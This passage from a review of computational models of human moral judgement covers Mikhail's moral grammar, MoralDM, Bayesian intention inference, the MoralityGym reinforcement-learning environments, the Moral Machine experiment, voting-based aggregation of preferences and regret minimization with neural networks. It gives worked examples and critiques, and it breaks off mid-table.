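Mikhail's evidence comes from asking people for their intuitions about carefully chosen cases, many based on criminal law and the law of torts. The grammar sorts acts into permissible and impermissible, so it can fit the order of the trolley cases but not the rates at which people judge each act permissible. Mikhail also claims less about mental steps than one might expect from a cognitive model, because he is mainly interested in the problem the mind has to solve and much less in the mechanism that solves it. Someone could accept his rules as a summary of people's judgements while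 doubting that people mentally build a tree to represent each act.

Mikhail has some evidence that the legal terms apply beyond trolley cases. Greene's brain-imaging studies used 25 stories about harming someone directly, and Greene took the brain activity as support for his theory. In *Any Animal Whatever*, Mikhail points out that all 25 acts are well-known crimes or torts. Twenty-two are battery or murder, two are rape or sexual battery, and one is a negligent failure. This is a good objection to Greene, because people might react emotionally to an act after recognising it as battery. But it is weak evidence for the grammar, because a legal label shared by nearly all the stories cannot explain why people object to some of these acts more than others.

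### MoralDM: protected values and old cases

*An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) describes MoralDM, a program from a group at Northwestern University that itself makes the choice in a dilemma. A language system converts the text of the dilemma into formal statements about the options and their consequences. MoralDM then reasons from general principles and compares the dilemma with cases it has already solved.

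The general principles depend on whether a choice would violate a sacred value, one that people refuse to trade for ordinary goods such as money. *Order of Magnitude Reasoning in Modeling Moral Decision-Making* describes how the program compares quantities only by order of magnitude to represent the different effects of sacred and ordinary values. This rough comparison can treat the difference between two outcomes as too small to justify breaking a rule, whereas a precise calculation would always favour saving one more life. The rough comparison is closer to how people talk about such choices. Sacred values differ between cultures, so a modeller could in principle adapt the list to the population, with more freedom than Mikhail's two rules allow.

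The other method looks for an earlier case with a similar structure and makes the corresponding choice. In *MoralDM* (2008), the group tested the program on simplified-English versions of stories from two psychology experiments. They report that it can model the experiments' results and improves as it accumulates examples.

Learning from examples brings the program closer to imitation, and imitation has the same problem. A program that matches stories by their features will treat the switch and footbridge stories as excellent precedents for each other, because both have a trolley, a track, five workers and one potential victim. In *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, Blass and Forbus (2015) also objected that MoralDM compared a new case with every case in its memory, which would take far too long with as much knowledge as a person has. They thought it implausible that people do this.

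Blass and Forbus addressed this problem by merging similar cases into generalisations, which keep the shared structure and lose much of the incidental detail. A quick search then picks a few candidates for closer comparison. They tested this on moral scenarios that are easy to confuse with one another, and generalisations led to more human-like judgements than individual cases did. This partly tests transfer, since the program has to ignore a misleading resemblance, but the new cases were still moral dilemmas of a familiar kind.

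Blass and Forbus also care about process fidelity for a reason beyond psychology. They argue that machines "need to learn and reason the same way we do" in moral matters if people are to trust them in high-stakes settings such as driving. This isn't obvious, since passengers might reasonably prefer a car that reasons unlike them and makes fewer mistakes. In a supplement, they add that criminals and psychopaths should not be able to program their machines to advance their own agendas, so Blass and Forbus too do not accept everybody's norms as the standard.

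### Inferring what someone intended

Mikhail's grammar treats intentions as good unless the story indicates otherwise. In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) turned that assumption into a probability. They modelled an observer who sees someone act, infers what the person was trying to do, and judges whether the act was permissible.

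The input is an influence diagram, a chart of a decision with nodes for the agent's choices, the events that may follow, and the things the agent values, and with arrows from causes to effects. In the switch case, the agent's choice determines which track the trolley takes, which determines who gets hit and who dies. In the simplest version, the five survivors have a value of 5 to the agent and the one death has a value of -1. Throwing a switch also has a small negative value, so an agent never does it without a reason.

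The modeller works out the agent's best plan and the outcome the agent can expect from it. To find which parts of that outcome the agent intended, the modeller removes nodes from the diagram and works out the best plan again. If the plan changes, the agent intended the removed nodes, because they were part of the reason for acting. Otherwise, they were side effects. The modeller looks for the smallest set of nodes whose removal changes the plan, so that irrelevant events don't count as intended.

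An observer usually doesn't know what the agent wants. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore gave their model some starting beliefs:

- There is a 10% chance that the agent wants to kill as many people as possible.
- Otherwise, there is a 5% chance for each track that the agent wants the people on it dead.
- There is a 55% chance that the agent gives loved ones more weight than strangers, in which case a brother counts as much as 30 strangers.

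The model also includes random variation in how much the agent values the people on each track. The researchers drew many imaginary agents from these beliefs, worked out what each would do, and discarded those whose plan did not match the observed act. The share of the remaining agents who meant to harm someone is the observer's estimate of the probability that the real agent meant to.

Permissibility then depends on this estimate, h, and on d, the number of lives saved minus the number lost:

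permissibility = 0.8 × 1 / (1 + exp(−7(0.3 − h))) + 0.2 × 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3d))

Suppose Hank throws a switch that saves five people and kills one. Ignoring the small penalty for acting, h is about 8% under the starting beliefs, because nearly all the imaginary agents who would do this are trying to save the five. The intention part of the formula is then 0.82 and the lives part is 0.77, so the predicted chance that someone will call the act permissible is 81%. If Hank instead saves one person and kills five, h rises to about 49%, because few well-meaning agents would do that, and the prediction falls to 22%.

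Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model with 100 people recruited online. Participants read 11 versions of the switch case, and in each one Hank threw the switch. Each track had one, two or five strangers on it, or Hank's brother. Participants said whether throwing the switch was permissible, whether Hank did it in order to kill the people on the side track, and whether he did it in order to save the people on the main track. They also rated whether Hank believed in valuing all lives equally or only loved ones.

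People found the act more permissible when it saved more people and killed fewer. They were less willing to let Hank kill his brother than a stranger, and less willing to let him save his brother when more strangers would die. In all 11 versions, they were more likely to say that he acted to save than that he acted to kill. They inferred that he put loved ones first if he saved his brother, and that he valued lives equally if he killed his brother to save strangers. The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97, or 0.95 with two of its five main parameters removed.

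### Would the plan work without him?

In the removal test, one asks whether the agent's plan would still save the five if the one person were absent.

In the switch case, the bystander would still throw the switch if nobody were on the side track. Removing the nodes for hitting and killing the worker therefore leaves the best plan unchanged, so his death is a side effect. If the modeller instead removes the nodes for the five, the bystander has no reason to throw the switch. The model therefore classifies saving them as intended.

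In the footbridge case, only a collision with the large man can stop the trolley before it kills the five. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues did not model this case, but their test would clearly count the collision as intended. If the modeller removes it from the diagram, pushing the man no longer saves anyone, so the best plan changes.

The model classifies his death, however, as a side effect. If the modeller removes only the node for killing him and keeps the collision, the trolley still stops and the agent would still push. In the loop case, where the trolley must hit a worker to stop, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues likewise find that the agent intends to hit the worker but not to kill him.

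The model therefore depends on a moral rule about what counts as harm, which the removal test can't provide. The loop and the footbridge are no worse than the switch if only an intended killing counts as harm, but much worse if an intended collision counts too. Mikhail's grammar has such a rule, since battery requires only the contact. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that an intention to harm could explain why people object more to the loop, but they offer only a qualitative explanation.

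Their formula predicts the size of the difference. The table lists its predictions for all three cases, using the settings they chose for the side track, alongside the shares of people who endorsed the sacrifice in the 42-country study by Awad and colleagues.

| Case | Predicted, if only intended killing is harm | Predicted, if an intended collision is also harm | Endorsed the sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
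| Switch | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Loop | 81% | 16% | 72% |
| Footbridge | 81% | 16% | 51% |

The exact match in the first row is luck, because the two studies asked different people different questions. In the other rows, which are more informative, people's answers lie between the two predictions, so intending a collision seems to matter, but much less than intending harm does in the side-track experiment. A modeller could add a parameter for how bad it is to intend a collision, but the model would still predict the same rate for the loop and the footbridge, because the removal test treats them alike. Explaining the 21-point gap between them requires another factor, such as personal force.

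### What the correlation covers

The 0.97 is impressive, but it comes only from cases with the ordinary side-track layout, where the person on the side track is not needed to save the others. The experiment therefore tested whether people can tell a rescuer from a murderer by whom he saved and whom he killed, but it did not test the distinction between means and side effects.

Intention and the number of deaths were also closely related across the 11 versions. Participants were most likely to infer an intention to kill when Hank killed his brother or saved no more people than he killed. An imitator with scores for a stranger and a brother, and some allowance for numbers, might have fitted the permissibility answers fairly well without representing intention. The answers about intention are harder for such an imitator to fit, because it does not represent why Hank acted. These answers still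 need to be interpreted with some caution, since participants may have attributed a bad motive to Hank because they disapproved of his choice. The cognitive model assumes instead that they disapproved because they inferred a bad motive.

The more distinctive prediction is about a layout that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues invented. One person is on the main track and five are on a side track, but the side track has its own switch leading to an empty third track. Someone throws the first switch, diverting the trolley from the one person towards the five. The model predicts that people will judge this permissible if they think the agent plans to throw the second switch too, because then nobody dies. The researchers left testing this for future work, but confirming it would be good evidence for a model of plans, since a model that scores victims on the trolley's current track would predict the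 opposite.

### Who draws the diagram?

Critics of these models can object that a person does the hard part before the model starts, by reading the story, deciding which events matter, and writing them down as a tree, a set of logical statements or an influence diagram. According to *Can We Understand Moral Thinking?* (2018), researchers had no idea how to program or train the features of human moral thinking into a machine, because they lacked a more general account of thinking. Nobody had explained how the words activate a set of concepts when people hear about a trolley and a footbridge.

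Dehghani and colleagues say they used a language system "to reduce tailorability", meaning to make it harder for a modeller to write the input in whatever way produces the right answer. But someone still had to rewrite the stories in simplified English, and a rewriter who knows the desired answer can choose which details to keep.

The choice of nodes can also determine the verdict. If a model of the footbridge case has a single node for "the trolley hits and kills the man", it implies that the agent intends to kill him, but if the collision and the death have separate nodes, it implies that the agent intends only the collision. A modeller could also separate the man's body blocking the track from the trolley hitting him, and conclude that the agent intends no harm. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness and have long debated it in discussions of double effect. The removal test doesn't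 solve it, because the test can only remove nodes that the modeller drew.

Language models can now do much of the work of turning a story into a diagram, so labour is less of an obstacle. Having one produce diagrams without access to people's answers, and then checking whether the predictions still hold, would be a real improvement. Researchers would still have to settle how finely to divide events. If the language model has learned from human writing which descriptions go with blame, it may also build part of the moral judgement into the diagram. A verdict credited to the removal test would then actually come from the language model.

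Sosa, Ullman and colleagues (2021) avoid written stories in *Moral dynamics* because stories usually tell participants what someone did and thought. They base moral judgement on people's ordinary understanding of how objects move (intuitive physics) and why people act (intuitive psychology). A model built this way has to infer more of what a story would state. This problem is more relevant to a self-driving car, which gets no written description of a pedestrian's plans.

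### Can the parts be reused?

The other half of the objection is that all this work has been on trolley problems. If the intention model works only for those, it is as narrow as a table of scores from a driving simulator and much harder to build.

Defenders can reply that cause, intention and welfare aren't specific to trolley cases. A modeller can draw an influence diagram for a doctor who gives a dying patient a dangerous dose of painkillers, and use the removal test to ask whether the doctor would still give the drug if it relieved pain without shortening life. A score for hitting a goat doesn't apply to that case. The intention model is also less narrow in that it gives definite predictions for layouts nobody has tested, including the one with two switches, whereas an imitator would need data on them first.

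Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2017) developed the reply into a proposal about how people learn general views on valuing others from only a few noisy examples of moral behaviour. In this proposal, a moral theory is a set of weights on abstract principles, and the weights determine how much another agent's interests count in one's own decisions. The calculation is recursive, so caring about someone can include caring about the people she cares about. A learner infers the weights from a few examples and then applies the principles elsewhere, rather than estimating separately how much to value each new person.

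The proposal explains how transfer could work but doesn't show that it does. The evidence for these models comes mostly from trolley cases, and the results of reusing the side-track settings, in the table above, are not encouraging. With a suitable rule about collisions, the parts carried over well enough to get the order of the switch and the loop right, but the numbers didn't carry over.

There is also reason to doubt that one fixed weight on intention would suit all moral judgements. The 2015 model always gives intention 80% of the weight, but people care less about intentions when an act is disgusting, as *Can We Understand Moral Thinking?* notes. In *Mental states*, a chapter on when a wrongdoer's beliefs, desires and intentions affect moral judgement, Kupfer and colleagues (2026) add that people also consider the mind of the person acted on, including whether that person consented.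 The 2015 model's diagram leaves out consent, so the model would give the same answer even if the man on the footbridge begged the bystander to push him. Mikhail's battery rule does take consent into account. A modeller could easily add consent to the diagram, but would then need data to find out how much it counts.

### Machines that act under ranked norms

The intention model represents someone judging another person's act. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests machines that have to act themselves. It contains 98 small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A simulated robot has to reach a goal square while trolleys move along their tracks, and it can pull levers or push people on the way.

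The robot earns a reward for reaching the goal, and the designers score its moral conduct separately. They rank norms in strict order of importance, in a list they call a morality chain. Each norm gets a score between 0 and 1. The overall score is an average, weighted so that a small improvement on a higher norm raises it more than complete success on all the norms below.

In one scenario, five people die if the robot does nothing, three die if it pulls a lever, and one dies if it pushes him onto the track. With two norms and the example setting that Rosen and colleagues use, the higher norm has a weight of 200 and the lower norm a weight of 1. The three choices then score as follows:

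| Choice | Deaths | Score if "do no personal harm" ranks first | Score if "minimise deaths" ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push one person | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

If avoiding personal harm ranks first, a robot that lets two extra people die loses only 0.002 points. The ranking is working as designed, but a reader who sees a score of 0.995 could easily think the robot had behaved almost perfectly.

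Rosen and colleagues trained robots with several standard reinforcement learning methods. They used PPO both with the task reward alone and with a moral penalty subtracted from that reward. They also used PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, which are designed to keep the moral cost below a set limit. The table gives average scores for the standard switch scenario, with minimising harm ranked first, and for the push-or-lever scenario, with avoiding personal harm ranked first.

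| Training method | Standard switch | Push or lever |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, task reward only | 0.037 | 0.413 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.024 | 0.347 |
| CPO | 0.890 | 0.704 |
| PPO with moral penalty | 0.935 | 0.931 |
| Random actions | 0.297 | 0.467 |

A robot trained only to reach the goal did worse than one acting at random, presumably because it learned to walk past the lever, which the random robot sometimes pulled by accident. PPO-Lagrangian did worse still, although it is designed to respect limits. The simple penalty worked best in every scenario that Rosen and colleagues report. But in a scenario that also let the robot sacrifice itself, random actions scored 0.955 and CPO only 0.849. The random robot may have satisfied the top norm simply because it was bad at pushing people.

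These scores measure how well the robots follow a ranking that the designers chose. The designers justify each ranking with findings from psychology and arguments from philosophy, but they do not score the robots against people's answers. The ranking based on Greene's dual-process theory puts avoiding personal harm to humans above minimising human deaths, so no number of lives saved could justify a push. About half the people in the 42-country study would push to save five. Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that a strict order cannot represent two norms of equal force, and that the footbridge differs from the switch in more ways than personal harm. The norm they implement covers harm caused by a personal action. Unlike Mikhail's tree and the removal test, it does not check whether the victim was used as a means.

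To show that morality chains apply more widely, Rosen and colleagues list rankings for about 40 other dilemmas, though they may not have built these as environments. When someone is speeding to a hospital, saving a life ranks above obeying the law. In the footbridge case, avoiding personal force ranks above saving many people, and for a self-driving car, saving many pedestrians ranks above the passenger's safety. The format can express all these verdicts, but the designer writes a new ranking for each dilemma and so decides which consideration should win before the machine begins.

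## The Moral Machine: millions of choices and whether machines should follow them

A designer who does not want to rank moral norms alone can ask the public. In June 2016, researchers led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened the Moral Machine, a website where anyone could say what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories in *The Moral Machine experiment*.

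A visitor to the site sees two pictures. In one the car stays on course and kills one group, and in the other it swerves and kills another. Each group has one to five characters from a cast of 20, which includes a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, doctors, executives, athletes, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. Each session has 13 dilemmas.

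One of the 13 dilemmas is completely random. The other 12 consist of two for each of six contrasts: men and women, young and old, fit and large, high and low status, humans and pets, and more lives and fewer. The site also randomly varies which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. This allows about 26 million different dilemmas.

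The researchers measured each preference as the difference between two probabilities, averaged over everything else that varied. For age, the probability of sparing the younger characters was 0.49 higher than the probability of sparing the older ones. If one side is always younger than the other, the younger side survived in about 75% of choices. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. People had weaker preferences for sparing women over men, athletes over large people, and executives over homeless people. They had a moderate preference for sparing pedestrians who crossed legally, and weak preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for letting the car stay on course.

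About 493,000 visitors answered questions about their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. None of these traits reversed a preference. Men and women both tended to spare women, for example, though women did so more strongly.

### Differences between countries

Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped those with similar preferences. They found three clusters:

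- The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. It has a much weaker preference for the young.
- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. It has a stronger preference for the young, for women and for the fit, and a weaker one for humans over pets.

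The preferences also correlate with national characteristics. People in individualistic cultures put more weight on saving the larger group. People in richer countries with stronger legal institutions are less inclined to spare jaywalkers. People in countries with greater income inequality favour high-status characters more strongly (a correlation of about 0.4).

The sample is enormous, but its members chose to take part, and a larger sample reduces random error, not the bias from self-selection. Awad and colleagues describe the sample as close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy population that might buy the first driverless cars, and warn policymakers not to treat the results as definitive evidence of what a society prefers. They are somewhat reassured that the clusters match cultural groupings other researchers had found with other surveys. This is reasonable evidence that the site measured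 something real about each country's visitors, but it can't show that those visitors' preferences are typical of their country.

### Estimating one person's weights from a few choices

National averages hide disagreement within a country. In the driving simulator, pooling all participants' choices produced a rule about self-sacrifice that very few of them followed. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) wanted to estimate separate weights for each person, which is hard with only 13 choices per person.

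They made the task easier in two ways. First, they replaced the characters with a smaller set of abstract features, such as female, old, doctor and non-human. A female doctor's value is the sum of the weights on her features, so a choice about any doctor or any woman also provides information about her. The value of an outcome is the sum over everyone it spares, and the pairwise-choice formula turns the difference in value between the two outcomes into a probability of swerving.

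Second, they used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which treats each person's weights as a variation on a group average. The model estimates the average, how much members differ from it, and each person's weights together. Someone who has made few informative choices gets an estimate close to the average, and each further choice can move it away.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the group's average weight on youth is 1, with a variance of 1 between members. One visitor's own choices suggest a weight of -1, but there are so few of them that this estimate has a variance of 3. The model weights each figure by the inverse of its variance:

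estimate = (1/1 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1)) / (1/1 + 1/3) = 0.5

The visitor's choices have halved the estimate but not reversed it. The model also learns which weights are correlated. If people who care about infants also tend to care about pregnant women, a choice about an infant shifts the estimates of both weights.

Kim and colleagues tested the hierarchical model by fitting it to the first eight choices of each respondent, in samples of 4 to 128 people, and predicting the other five. They compared it with three simpler models. One gave each character the same value for everybody, another did the same for each abstract feature, and the third estimated each person's weights separately, with no group. The hierarchical model kept improving as respondents were added, but the model without a group did not, because it estimated each person's weights from that person's choices alone.

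Kim and colleagues also analysed response times in 22,451 choices by Americans. People answered faster when the model gave one option a high probability and slower when it put the chances near 50%. The researchers take this as evidence that the model is a good representation of how people resolve dilemmas, but it is weak evidence that the model follows the same process people do. Close decisions take longer in many kinds of task, so any model that can distinguish close dilemmas from easy ones should show the same pattern.

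### Letting models of the voters vote

Kim and colleagues left open how to get from many people's weights to one decision. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed an answer in four steps:

1. Collect choices between pairs of outcomes.
2. Use each voter's choices to learn a model of what that voter would prefer in any dilemma.
3. Combine the models into one that summarises the whole population.
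4. When a car faces a dilemma, use the summary to work out how the population would rank the available outcomes, and apply a voting rule to the rankings.

They did this with 18.3 million choices from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine, about 14 per visitor. The last step applies only after every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not settle it.

A voting rule can change its choice when outcomes it would not have chosen are removed. Suppose a car has five possible outcomes, and the population is evenly split between the rankings x, u, v, y, w and y, w, x, u, v. The Borda count gives an outcome one point for every outcome ranked below it. Over the two rankings, x gets six points and y gets five, so the car picks x. If u and v become impossible, y beats x by three points to two, even though nobody has changed their mind and the car would not have chosen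 u or v.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that neither problem arises with their kind of summary. This summary gives each outcome a single average score and treats people's disagreement as random variation around it, with the same spread for every outcome. Under that assumption, the outcome with the highest average score is a winner under all the common voting rules, and removing losing outcomes no longer changes the Borda count's winner. The car only has to compute the scores and pick the outcome with the highest one. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, a 2022 follow-up, reaches the same choice by a different method, in which one outcome beats another if a majority prefers it.

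The result is elegant, but the important decision comes earlier, when the algorithm summarises the voters by averaging their weights. Suppose three quarters of voters care only about sparing the younger side, with a weight of 1, and the rest care only about numbers, with a weight of 1 for each extra life. The averages are 0.75 for youth and 0.25 for each extra life. If the car must hit either one child or five adults, it hits the child, because the four extra lives are worth 1 and the child's youth is worth 0.75. In a direct vote, three quarters of these voters would have saved the child.

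The averaged answer may be better because it lets a minority prevail when a lot is at stake for them. But the theorem doesn't show that it is better, because it only concerns votes by the imaginary population that the summary describes. Averaging also gives more influence to people whose choices are more consistent, because the formula represents consistency as larger weights. A visitor who always applies one crude rule could have more influence than one who hesitates, unless the designer first rescales everyone's weights.

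If the two groups want exact opposites, with equally large weights, the average always favours the larger group and the minority loses every time. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) takes its name from this danger. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) adds that voters should not be able to gain by lying about their preferences or voting several times, which is a concern for a website that anyone can visit.

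### Using an imitator to correct a theory

So far the choices have served to predict more choices. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used them to find out what a theory of moral judgement had missed. The journal version of their article appeared in 2020. Their method goes as follows:

1. Train a neural network on the choices. This is a program that learns its own ways of combining the inputs by adjusting thousands of numbers, without any theory of morality.
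2. Fit a simple model, whose terms a person can understand, to the same choices.
3. List the dilemmas on which the two models disagree most.
4. Work out what these dilemmas have in common, and add it to the simple model as a new principle.
5. Repeat until the simple model predicts about as well as the network.

Psychologists usually compare a model with the data directly. The trouble is that the data contain noise. Write y for the observed choices in a dilemma, f for the true tendency behind them, g for the simple model's prediction, and σ² for the variance of the noise. The average squared error is then

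E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ²

Only the first term on the right comes from flaws in the theory. With a very large number of dilemmas, the biggest errors will mostly be due to extreme noise, which a better theory could not explain. A network trained on millions of choices smooths out much of this noise. Once the network's errors are small enough, the theory's disagreements with the network are a better guide to its mistakes than its disagreements with the data. The name "scientific regret minimization" refers to this focus on errors that a better theory could have avoided.

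In one dilemma, a car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats in the other lane. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 people chose to kill the humans. The simple model predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%, and in 44 similar dilemmas the share was between 11.3% and 25.5%. Agrawal and colleagues call the result noise, but a fault in the data or many answers from one source seems more likely, because chance could not move 649 independent answers that far. In either case, comparing the result with the network's prediction kept them from inventing a principle to explain it.

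### What the network revealed

They worked with 15.2 million choices in which both groups were pedestrians. Their first model, a value-of-life model, added up the scores of the characters on each side. The second used only two principles: a penalty for saving a side if the car had to swerve to do it, and a penalty for people crossing illegally. The hybrid model combined the two and had 22 parameters, compared with more than 3,000 for the network.

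The most useful disagreements involved people crossing illegally. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), an earlier version of the work, gives an example in which a pregnant woman crosses on red in front of the car and a cat crosses legally in the other lane. People saved the woman 77.9% of the time. The network predicted 79.7%, but the choice model predicted only 41.1%, because its penalties for swerving and illegal crossing together outweighed the difference in value between a woman and a cat. In the pairwise-choice formula, the model's value for saving her was 0.36 lower than its value for saving the cat, when it should have been about 1.26 higher.

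Raising every human's score would correct this case but also exaggerate the value of each additional person when both groups are human. People seem instead to apply a rule that humans come before animals, almost regardless of who broke the law. The researchers added that rule. They found a similar pattern when the old faced the young, then added a term for each of the six contrasts the website builds its dilemmas around.

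Later rounds added narrower groups, such as doctors and pregnant women, and then combinations, such as a dilemma of humans against animals in which the car is heading for humans who are crossing illegally. The table gives the share of choices each model predicted correctly in dilemmas it had not seen. It also gives the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen "save the left side" answer above a randomly chosen "save the right side" answer.

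| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Two principles only | 63.0% | 0.631 |
| Value of life only | 71.9% | 0.779 |
| Hybrid | 75.6% | 0.814 |
| With the six contrasts | 76.0% | 0.823 |
| With further contrasts | 76.4% | 0.825 |
| With two-way combinations | 76.4% | 0.829 |
| With three-way combinations | 76.8% | 0.830 |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.833 |
| Looking up what most people chose | 80.4% | 0.890 |

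The last row is roughly the upper limit on prediction, though it is slightly too high because the researchers calculated it from the same answers it predicts. People disagree about the same dilemma, so nobody could predict every choice without knowing who made it.

The four rounds of work raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points in total, but correcting errors like the one about the pregnant woman, where the hybrid model gets the majority's choice wrong, barely changes an average over millions of dilemmas. Adding two facts about the situation to the value-of-life model had already gained 3.7 points, three times as much as the four rounds combined.

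A more serious doubt about the six contrasts is that the website's designers built most of the dilemmas around them, so visitors may have noticed what each dilemma seemed to be about, such as age, and answered that question. Real collisions aren't designed around such contrasts, and a principle that applies when "the only difference is age" may describe how people respond to this website more than how they think about traffic.

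### Testing three discoveries on new people

Searching a large dataset for patterns will turn up some false ones. Agrawal and colleagues therefore announced three predictions in advance and tested them on about 2,000 new participants recruited online.

The first was that people exclude criminals from the rule that humans come before animals. Participants chose between saving a dog and saving a human, who was either a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. In all 18 comparisons, they saved the criminal less often than the others, by 11 to 28 percentage points. The researchers call this criminal dehumanization. The model already gave criminals a low score, but it still made mistakes until the researchers also removed criminals from the category that the rule protects.

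The second discovery was an age of responsibility. People apparently excuse a child who crosses on red but not an adult who crosses with her. Adding an adult woman to each side of a choice between a girl and an old woman should change nothing under the pairwise-choice formula, because the two added scores cancel out. Adding the women made little difference when the girl was crossing legally or there was no signal, but when she was crossing illegally, it made people less willing to save her side. In the experiment, three of the four predicted differences appeared, and seven of the eight comparisons predicted to show no difference showed none.

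The explanation in terms of a child's responsibility fits the results better than the idea that each additional lawbreaker makes a side look worse. If that idea were right, adding an adult to the old woman's side should also have made a difference when her side was crossing illegally and the girl's side legally, but in nearly all those comparisons it didn't.

The third discovery concerns crossings without a signal. When the car was heading for a woman or an athlete, people treated the pedestrian about halfway between a legal and an illegal one. When it was heading for a man or a large person, they treated the pedestrian almost as if he or she were crossing illegally. All eight predictions about this held. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that this is motivated reasoning, in which people assume that whoever is in the car's path is at fault unless they want to save that person.

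These experiments show how a network that imitates human choices can help researchers build a cognitive model. The network does not explain the choices, but researchers can use it to identify which of a theory's errors are worth explaining, and their explanations then yield predictions that an experiment can refute. The finished model is still a model of pairwise choices and does not describe the mental steps behind them. The experiments also do not test transfer to a new context, because the new participants saw dilemmas made with the Moral Machine's own design tool.

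The researchers had to read through the disagreements and name the principles themselves. They argue that this is a safeguard, because a person can reject a pattern that makes no psychological sense. They listed automating this step as future work, which *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) takes up.

### Should a car do what most people choose?

A model that reproduces people's choices also reproduces their contempt for criminals and their readiness to blame large people. A designer can at least see these attitudes in the interpretable model and remove them, whereas a neural network contains them in a form nobody can read.

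Noothigattu and colleagues note that philosophers have failed to agree on the true principles of ethics. They argue that without such principles, a machine can still make decisions by aggregating people's opinions. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that this treats survey data as a proxy for moral facts, for example when a designer calls a car's decisions correct because they match the Moral Machine data.

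Noothigattu and colleagues quote an earlier paper by Conitzer and others, which suggests that combining many people's views will cancel out one person's odd moral mistakes. This would make a crowd wiser than its members, which is one possible defence of having machines follow its choices. The defence doesn't cover prejudices that most people share, because averaging preserves them and makes them look more certain.

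People in more unequal countries are more likely to choose to save an executive over a homeless person. A manufacturer that tuned its cars to local preferences would sell the cars most biased towards the rich in the places where the poor are already worst off. Awad and colleagues suggest that regularly encountering inequality may shape people's moral preferences. If so, cars that copied those preferences would reproduce an existing injustice.

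A defender of aggregation could argue that the majority has authority, as the winner of an election does, whether or not it is right. This is a better argument, but it fits the Moral Machine poorly because the site's visitors selected themselves and were playing what its designers call a "serious game". Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that the site was originally built to understand how people decide, and that the idea of using the data to automate decisions came later.

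The Moral Machine's designers mostly claim less than their critics suppose. They write that public preferences "should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of ethical policy". They argue mainly on practical grounds that if citizens reject the rules ethicists choose, they won't buy the cars or tolerate them on the road, and will lose any safety the cars would have brought. This gives a government a good reason to learn what people think but a weaker reason to obey them, since it could also explain its rules and change their minds. Cecchini and colleagues mention that several researchers now favour a compromise that combines laypeople's intuitions with experts' judgement.

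The psychologists Powell, Cheng and Waldmann also point out that people may want a machine to act differently from a human driver. A driver can give panic as an excuse, but a manufacturer decides in advance how every car it sells will act. This is a stronger objection to the Osnabrück proposal, which takes its values from people acting as drivers, than to the Moral Machine, which asks visitors what a self-driving car should do. But those visitors may not have wanted the car to judge between people at all. According to *Machine Morality*, an article in the University of North Carolina's research magazine *Endeavors*, the psychologist Yochanan Bigman argues that people don't want machines to make moral decisions because machines lack a "complete mind".

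### The answer that visitors could not give

The Moral Machine doesn't let people answer that a car should treat everyone equally. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested what people would choose if they had that option. They recruited 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched the population. Half had to say which group a car should kill and which it should save, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's results. The other half could also say the car should treat both groups equally.

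When forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was available. These results are compatible, since a person may believe that sex should not matter and still have a preference when forced to choose. But the forced choices then measure a preference that people would rather not act on, which makes them a questionable basis for programming a car.

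Bigman and Gray imagine a Moral Machine that makes people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might well show a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars. Bigman and Gray see no reason to treat sex, age or status differently from race.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, the Moral Machine's designers pointed out that the first two answers in the new survey used the word "kill" and the third did not. An equally accurate third answer would say that the car should indiscriminately kill children and elderly people, and fewer people might choose that. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection with a second study, in which the third answer said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still preferred that answer on the questions about sex,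 fitness and status, but the designers noted that support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

They also said that a visitor who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it when choosing. If millions had done so, the preference for the young would have disappeared from the results. They also had unpublished data from sliders that visitors could set after a session. Each feature had its own slider, with the midpoint meaning that the feature should not count, and 585,531 people moved at least one.

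| Feature | Moral Machine choices | With equal treatment on offer (Bigman and Gray) | Most common slider answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Spare women | 97.9% treat equally | No preference |
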